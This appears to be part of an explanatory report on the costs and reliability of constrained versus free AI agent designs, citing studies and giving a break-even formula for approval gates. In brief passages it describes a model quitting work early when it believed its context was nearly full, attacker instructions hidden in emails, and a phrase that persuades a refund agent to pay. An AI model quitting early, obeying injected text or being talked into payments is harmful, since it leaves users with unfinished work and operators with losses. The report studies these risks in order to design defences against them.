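Logs, approvals and tests add to the cost of both designs. Most other costs depend on the design, and they fall on different people:

| Cost | Constrained system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and delay | The operator pays for every step and check, even on easy cases, but can predict the bill | The model decides how much work to do, so the bill and the user's wait vary from case to case |
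| Writing and updating | Engineers and specialists write the steps, forms and rules, and rewrite them when the business changes | Engineers write tools, permissions and tests, but little about the steps |
| Cases that nobody foresaw | Customers wait while staff handle them | The model improvises, and the customer or the operator bears the loss if it improvises badly |
| Training | Often none | The model's developer usually pays and recovers the cost through its prices |
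| A new model | Engineers repair prompts and remove steps that the model no longer needs | Engineers repeat the tests of whole tasks, and any training of their own |

### Tokens and time

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product from June 2025 in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search in parallel. In the company's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats. Multi-agent systems therefore used nearly 4 times as many tokens as single agents, although the two may have had different tasks.

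On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Much of this advantage probably came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve a problem. A better model can be a cheaper way to improve results, since moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

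A system that is free to choose its own steps can also waste tokens. Early versions of the product started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research.

How much running costs matter depends on whose time the agent saves. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. Engineers on those teams considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of the medical staff and senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. Delay was often acceptable too. In a separate survey, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The main exceptions were systems such as voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation.

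Token costs matter more for frequent, low-value tasks. An extra dollar of tokens is 0.2% of the value of a $500 report, but 20% of the value of a $5 customer query.

### When a new model arrives

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built a three-agent harness for writing whole applications. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. He gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request to build a video game maker. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

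The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play. Rajasekaran, who designed the harness, judged the results of only one request and didn't report what a single agent could do with $200.

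Much of the harness soon became unnecessary. Rajasekaran points out that each component reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. An earlier harness repeatedly replaced its agent with a fresh one because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it believed its context was almost full. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so he dropped the replacements. When Opus 4.6 arrived, he also stopped dividing the work into single features and moved the evaluator to the end of the run.

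Rajasekaran first removed many parts at once, but performance fell and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The evaluator remained useful only for work the model couldn't do reliably by itself. A team that never repeats such tests may keep paying for checks its current model no longer needs.

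A new model can also break a system that worked. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, scaffolding and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, so some teams had to keep an old model running alongside a new one. Training a model for the task doesn't avoid this, because the team must retrain it when the underlying model changes. This was one reason 14 of the 20 teams used models without further training, and only one used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

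Payment limits and other rules about what an agent may do don't become outdated in this way.

### What do organisations deploy?

Sixteen of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied in depth follow structured workflows. One helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order, but an agent decides how to carry out each step. Only one of the 20 explores without such limits, and it works in an isolated environment where software tests its changes before they reach production.

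The survey results are consistent with this. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. The survey included 86 deployed systems, counting pilots, but respondents could skip questions.

These figures show which designs builders chose, but not whether those were good choices. Pan and colleagues looked for systems that had reached users, so they can't compare how often fixed and free designs fail before that point. They also recruited partly through their own professional networks. The data end in November 2025, when the strongest models in use included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If teams limited the number of steps because those models were unreliable, newer systems may run for more steps.

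A later study looks at designs that people share publicly. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect models and other software by drawing a graph of steps. They traced what lies between a model's output and any action on an outside service, such as sending an email:

| Between the model and an outside action | Share of templates |
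|---|---|
| Rules, parsing or branching, but no person | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 26.5% |
| A person's approval | 2.8% |
| The output reaches no outside action | 22.7% |
| The software could not trace the path | 6.2% |

The 2.8% figure overstates human approval in one way, because a template counts even if only one of its several paths goes through a person. Only about 30% of templates had any error handling, and Tang and colleagues could link it to a model's output in just 11%. Many of these workflows fix the order of steps but never check the result, so a fixed order alone doesn't make a system fully constrained.

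A template is a starting point, often a tutorial, and the company that adopts it may add checks. A person may also review the result outside the workflow, for instance by reading a message before acting on it. This could explain why the templates seem to contradict the survey, in which 74% of deployed systems relied on people to check the output.

### Three engineering accounts

Sometimes the cheapest way to make a step reliable is to stop using a model for it. *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* (Sharma and Hegde) describes a system at the software company Salesforce that was meant to reduce wasted computing capacity. There, 86% of containers (isolated packages of running software) used less than 20% of the processing power reserved for them. The agent had to find the setting that controlled each reservation and propose a lower value. This was hard even for people because several configuration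 systems could override one another.

At first, the engineers kept adding instructions for special cases, until the prompt resembled a program written in English. They then divided the work among agents for discovery, planning, editing and verification, but the same input could still lead to different plans. In the design that worked, one agent described the settings in a structured form, an ordinary optimisation program calculated the changes, and another agent applied them. Builds and automatic tests then checked the result.

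Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically but give no figures. The optimisation program always gives the same answer for the same input, but it would optimise the wrong setting if the first agent misread the configuration.

Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, raised a different objection to teams in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*. He argued that every action contains unstated decisions, so agents working in parallel make choices that conflict. In his example, two sub-agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't fit it. Giving both the full task keeps them from misunderstanding which game to copy, but they may still choose different visual styles. Yan recommended one agent with one continuous context.

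Anthropic published its favourable account of multi-agent research a day later. The two posts disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different work. Agents that search the web only read, so they can't make conflicting changes. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have less work that can be done in parallel than research does.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) partly revised his position in *Multi-Agents*. He still advises against having many agents write in parallel, but Cognition now uses several agents on tasks where only one of them makes changes. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. It works best without the coding agent's context, partly because it has to work out what the code does on its own. False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a check, and Yan doesn't say how many of the review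 agent's warnings are false, though Devin filters them using what it knows about the user's instructions.

Cost is another reason for Cognition's change of approach. The company tried to save money by having a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, do most of the work and consult a larger one when necessary. SWE-1.5 was too weak to detect when it needed the larger model or to write useful queries for it. Pairing two strong models worked better, with each consulting the other on the kinds of problem the other handled best, but this gives up much of the saving.

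### When does it help to go back?

A workflow that only moves forward can't return to intake when the coverage check reveals that a builder cut the cable. Letting it return requires extra decisions and may cause loops. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) measures when the benefits of returning to earlier steps outweigh these drawbacks.

They compared a single agent with three workflows. In the forward-only workflow, an agent could repeat its current step or move on, but could not return to an earlier one. In the other two, a model could choose any step next, guided by written criteria. One used steps written for the particular task, and the other used one set of general steps for the whole benchmark. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average number of tool calls in successful runs.

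| Benchmark | Single agent | Forward only | Free, task-specific steps | Free, general steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 94.3% (7) | 88.0% (12) | 85.2% (11) | 93.9% (9) |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82.5% (16) | 61.0% (26) | 50.4% (22) | 71.5% (22) |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 45.5% (23) | 36.4% (63) | 15.2% (69) | 36.4% (69) |
| ALFWorld | 33.8% (13) | 44.3% (35) | 58.2% (30) | 56.7% (29) |
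| Finance-Agent | 12.4% (3) | 10.5% (3) | 14.3% (5) | 15.2% (6) |

Going back helped most in ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks in a simulated home and has to search for objects. If a mug isn't where the agent expected, it makes sense to search again. Both free workflows succeeded more often than the forward-only workflow and used slightly fewer tool calls.

In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by gathering and combining ingredients in the right order. The single agent did best and used the fewest calls. It was also free to choose the order of its steps, so its success is evidence against the overhead of managing a graph of steps, not against that freedom. Among the workflows, the result depended on how the steps were written. The free workflow with general steps beat the forward-only one at depths 2 and 3, while the free workflow with task-specific steps lost at every depth.

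Gharzeddine and Saab suspect that detailed, task-specific criteria are brittle. To test this, they replaced the agent's chosen next step with a different one half the time. At depths 2 and 3, the workflow with general steps kept 96% and 94% of its normal success rate, while the workflow with task-specific steps kept 59% and 34%.

The differences on Finance-Agent, whose questions require web research, are too small to mean much. Every method failed on most questions, and returning to an earlier step is little use if the search tools don't find the right evidence. The depth-4 result also deserves little weight because it covers only 11 tasks. Gharzeddine and Saab used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, so that differences between workflows would be visible. A stronger model might recover from a failed search without any workflow, so the ALFWorld gain may disappear with one.

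### Fixing only some of the decisions

Many practical systems fix some decisions and leave others to the model. The insurance-approval system fixes the order of the steps but lets the agent decide how to carry out each one. The operator knows that the coverage lookup comes first and can test each step separately, while the agent can adapt to an unusual medical record. However, because the structure is fixed, an agent that discovers a problem outside its step may have no way to report it.

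The reverse arrangement lets an agent act freely until it tries something that is hard to undo. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed lets agents investigate software incidents with read-only access and report to an engineer, who decides what to change. Other teams let agents write code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and run checks before the code leaves it.

An approval gate needs rules for what happens if nobody responds. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n workflow in which a model drafts content and sends it to a person through Slack or email. If the person approves the content, the workflow publishes it. If they reject it, it goes to a separate procedure, and if they don't respond in time, the request goes to a manager.

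Approvals can easily cost more than the model. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each case costs $2 per case. Another n8n workflow reduces that cost by sending only ambiguous cases to a person. Claude extracts the amounts and dates from uploaded invoices, then code looks for duplicates and checks the extracted values against a database. The code doesn't compare the extracted total with the original invoice, though, so a plausible misreading could pass without review.

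### Generating and storing workflows

If writing workflows is the main expense, a model can write them instead. ZipperGen allows this at run time, but guarantees only that the agents will coordinate correctly. In *Meta-Agent*, Xu and Tai (2026) also try to check the work itself, before and during a run.

The system first divides the task among a few agents and specifies each one's inputs, outputs and requirements. It looks up information on the web, then writes the agents' prompts and tool settings. Before anything runs, software checks that each agent's code is well formed, and a model simulates how the agent would behave on sample inputs. If a check fails, the system redoes only the stage that caused the failure.

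During the run, a verifier examines each output before the next agent receives it. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether any two numbers are closer together than a threshold, and the coding agent writes "at most" instead of "less than". The repair depends on the source of the mistake:

- If the analyst's notes specified "less than", the coding agent tries again.
- If the analyst overlooked the distinction, the analyst repeats its step before the coding agent does.
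- If no agent in the workflow could have solved the problem, the system redesigns that part of the workflow.

With GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for AFlow, an earlier system that designs workflows automatically. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, removing verification lowered the score by 7.1 points, and removing planning lowered it by 3.5.

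This is modest evidence for checking generated workflows. Xu and Tai ran each configuration once and took AFlow's scores from another paper. They also don't report how much the extra searches, checks and retries cost, so AFlow might have scored as well with the same budget. The simulated test is limited because a model predicts what the agent would do and may miss the same problems the agent misses.

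A system that writes and checks a new workflow for every request also can't spread the cost of that work across requests. Geambasu and colleagues propose an AI Workflow Store, in which AI agents build and test a workflow once and many users share it. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An agent that improvises would search the inbox, where any message could contain an attacker's instructions, while it had access to a booking tool and many others.

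A careful design process might instead lead to a model that examines each incoming email and adds a "Book this Recommendation" button if the link leads to a trusted site. Nothing happens until the user clicks the button, so an attacker who fooled the model could at worst add a misplaced button.

Whether a workflow store is affordable depends on how often people make similar requests. If building and maintaining a workflow costs $10,000, each use costs 50 cents when people use it 20,000 times, but $100 when they use it 100 times. A more general workflow attracts more uses but is harder to test thoroughly. The store also adds costs because someone has to update workflows when outside services change and keep out malicious ones that could reach every user. No experiments have tested the proposal, so both the gain in reliability and the amount of reuse are hypotheses.

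### A rule for choosing

These costs and benefits can be combined in a simple formula for the average value of one attempt:

net value = sV − hL − c

s is the share of tasks the system completes, and V is the value of a completed task. h is the share of attempts that cause a harmful error, L is the average loss from such an error, and c is the running cost. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. V is $50 throughout.

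| | Free system | Constrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate, s | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Harmful-error rate, h | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Running cost, c | $1 | $2 |
| Net value | $44 − 0.02L | $38 − 0.002L |

The free system is $6 ahead when L is zero, but it loses 1.8 cents more than the constrained system for every dollar of L. The constrained system is therefore the better choice once L exceeds 6 / 0.018, or about $333. The free system loses money overall once L passes about $2,200, and the constrained system does once L passes $19,000.

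A higher V favours the free system because it completes more tasks. If V is $500, the crossing point rises from $333 to about $2,830. If the constrained system costs $60,000 more to build and maintain, that adds $6 per task over 10,000 tasks and raises the crossing point from $333 to $667. Over 100,000 tasks, it adds only 60 cents per task, and the crossing point is $367.

The formula assigns an uncompleted task a value of zero, although an agent that stops halfway can leave a mess for someone to clean up. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, which is wrong for a business that couldn't survive the larger loss.

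### A report, a refund and a drug order

A third option is a free agent with a gate before harmful actions. Suppose it completes 85% of tasks, has the constrained system's harmful-error rate of 0.002, and costs $1.50. The drop of five points in completion is close to the difference in the Concordat experiment with Claude Haiku. The net values with illustrative losses are:

| Task | Loss, L | Free | Constrained | Free with a gate |
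|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research report | $100 | $42.00 | $37.80 | $40.80 |
| Refund | $500 | $34.00 | $37.00 | $40.00 |
| Drug order | $1,000,000 | −$19,956 | −$1,962 | −$1,959 |

For a research report, the free system is the better choice if a mistake creates only an hour or two of extra work for the reader. Its real advantage may be larger, because nobody can list the right searches in advance and a fixed workflow may complete far fewer than 80% of reports. The fixed workflow is better if someone makes a large investment based on the report without checking it, since L then depends on the investment.

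**Refund.** The gated agent is the best choice because it can discuss an unusual complaint freely while code controls the payment. A cap on each refund also limits most losses. But the formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. If customers discover a phrase that persuades the agent to pay, they will repeat it, so the builder also needs a limit on total refunds.

None of the three systems should place drug orders alone. If a pharmacist reviews each of the constrained system's orders for $10, the system breaks even only if fewer than about 1 in 36,000 orders causes harm, so the pharmacist would have to catch 98.6% of the harmful errors. Confirming such a low rate by testing alone would take more than 100,000 orders without a harmful error. Code that blocks orders with excessive doses or drugs the patient is known to be allergic to would leave fewer errors for the pharmacist to catch.

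If the hospital has to order the drug anyway, the constrained system should be compared with the existing process, in which people also make mistakes, rather than with doing nothing. The system can therefore still be worth using when its value is negative. For example, if the existing process caused harm in 0.3% of orders, switching to the constrained system would reduce the average loss by $1,000 per order.

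### Getting the numbers

A public benchmark is a poor source for s unless it resembles the job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management is 88% digital by the paper's measure but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%.

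A small test on real tasks is more useful for estimating s. Anthropic began with about 20 realistic queries, because early changes to an agent can have effects large enough to see in a few cases, such as raising the success rate from 30% to 80%. Such a test can also provide the single-agent baseline needed to apply the rough 45% threshold for adding agents.

Twenty runs are too few to estimate h, since a system that causes harm 2% of the time would get through them without a harmful error about two times in three. In 500 runs, the free system in the example would make about ten harmful errors and the constrained one about one, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The builder has to inspect what the agents did in those runs as well as the final results, since scoring by outcome missed most of the unconfirmed bookings in the Concordat test.
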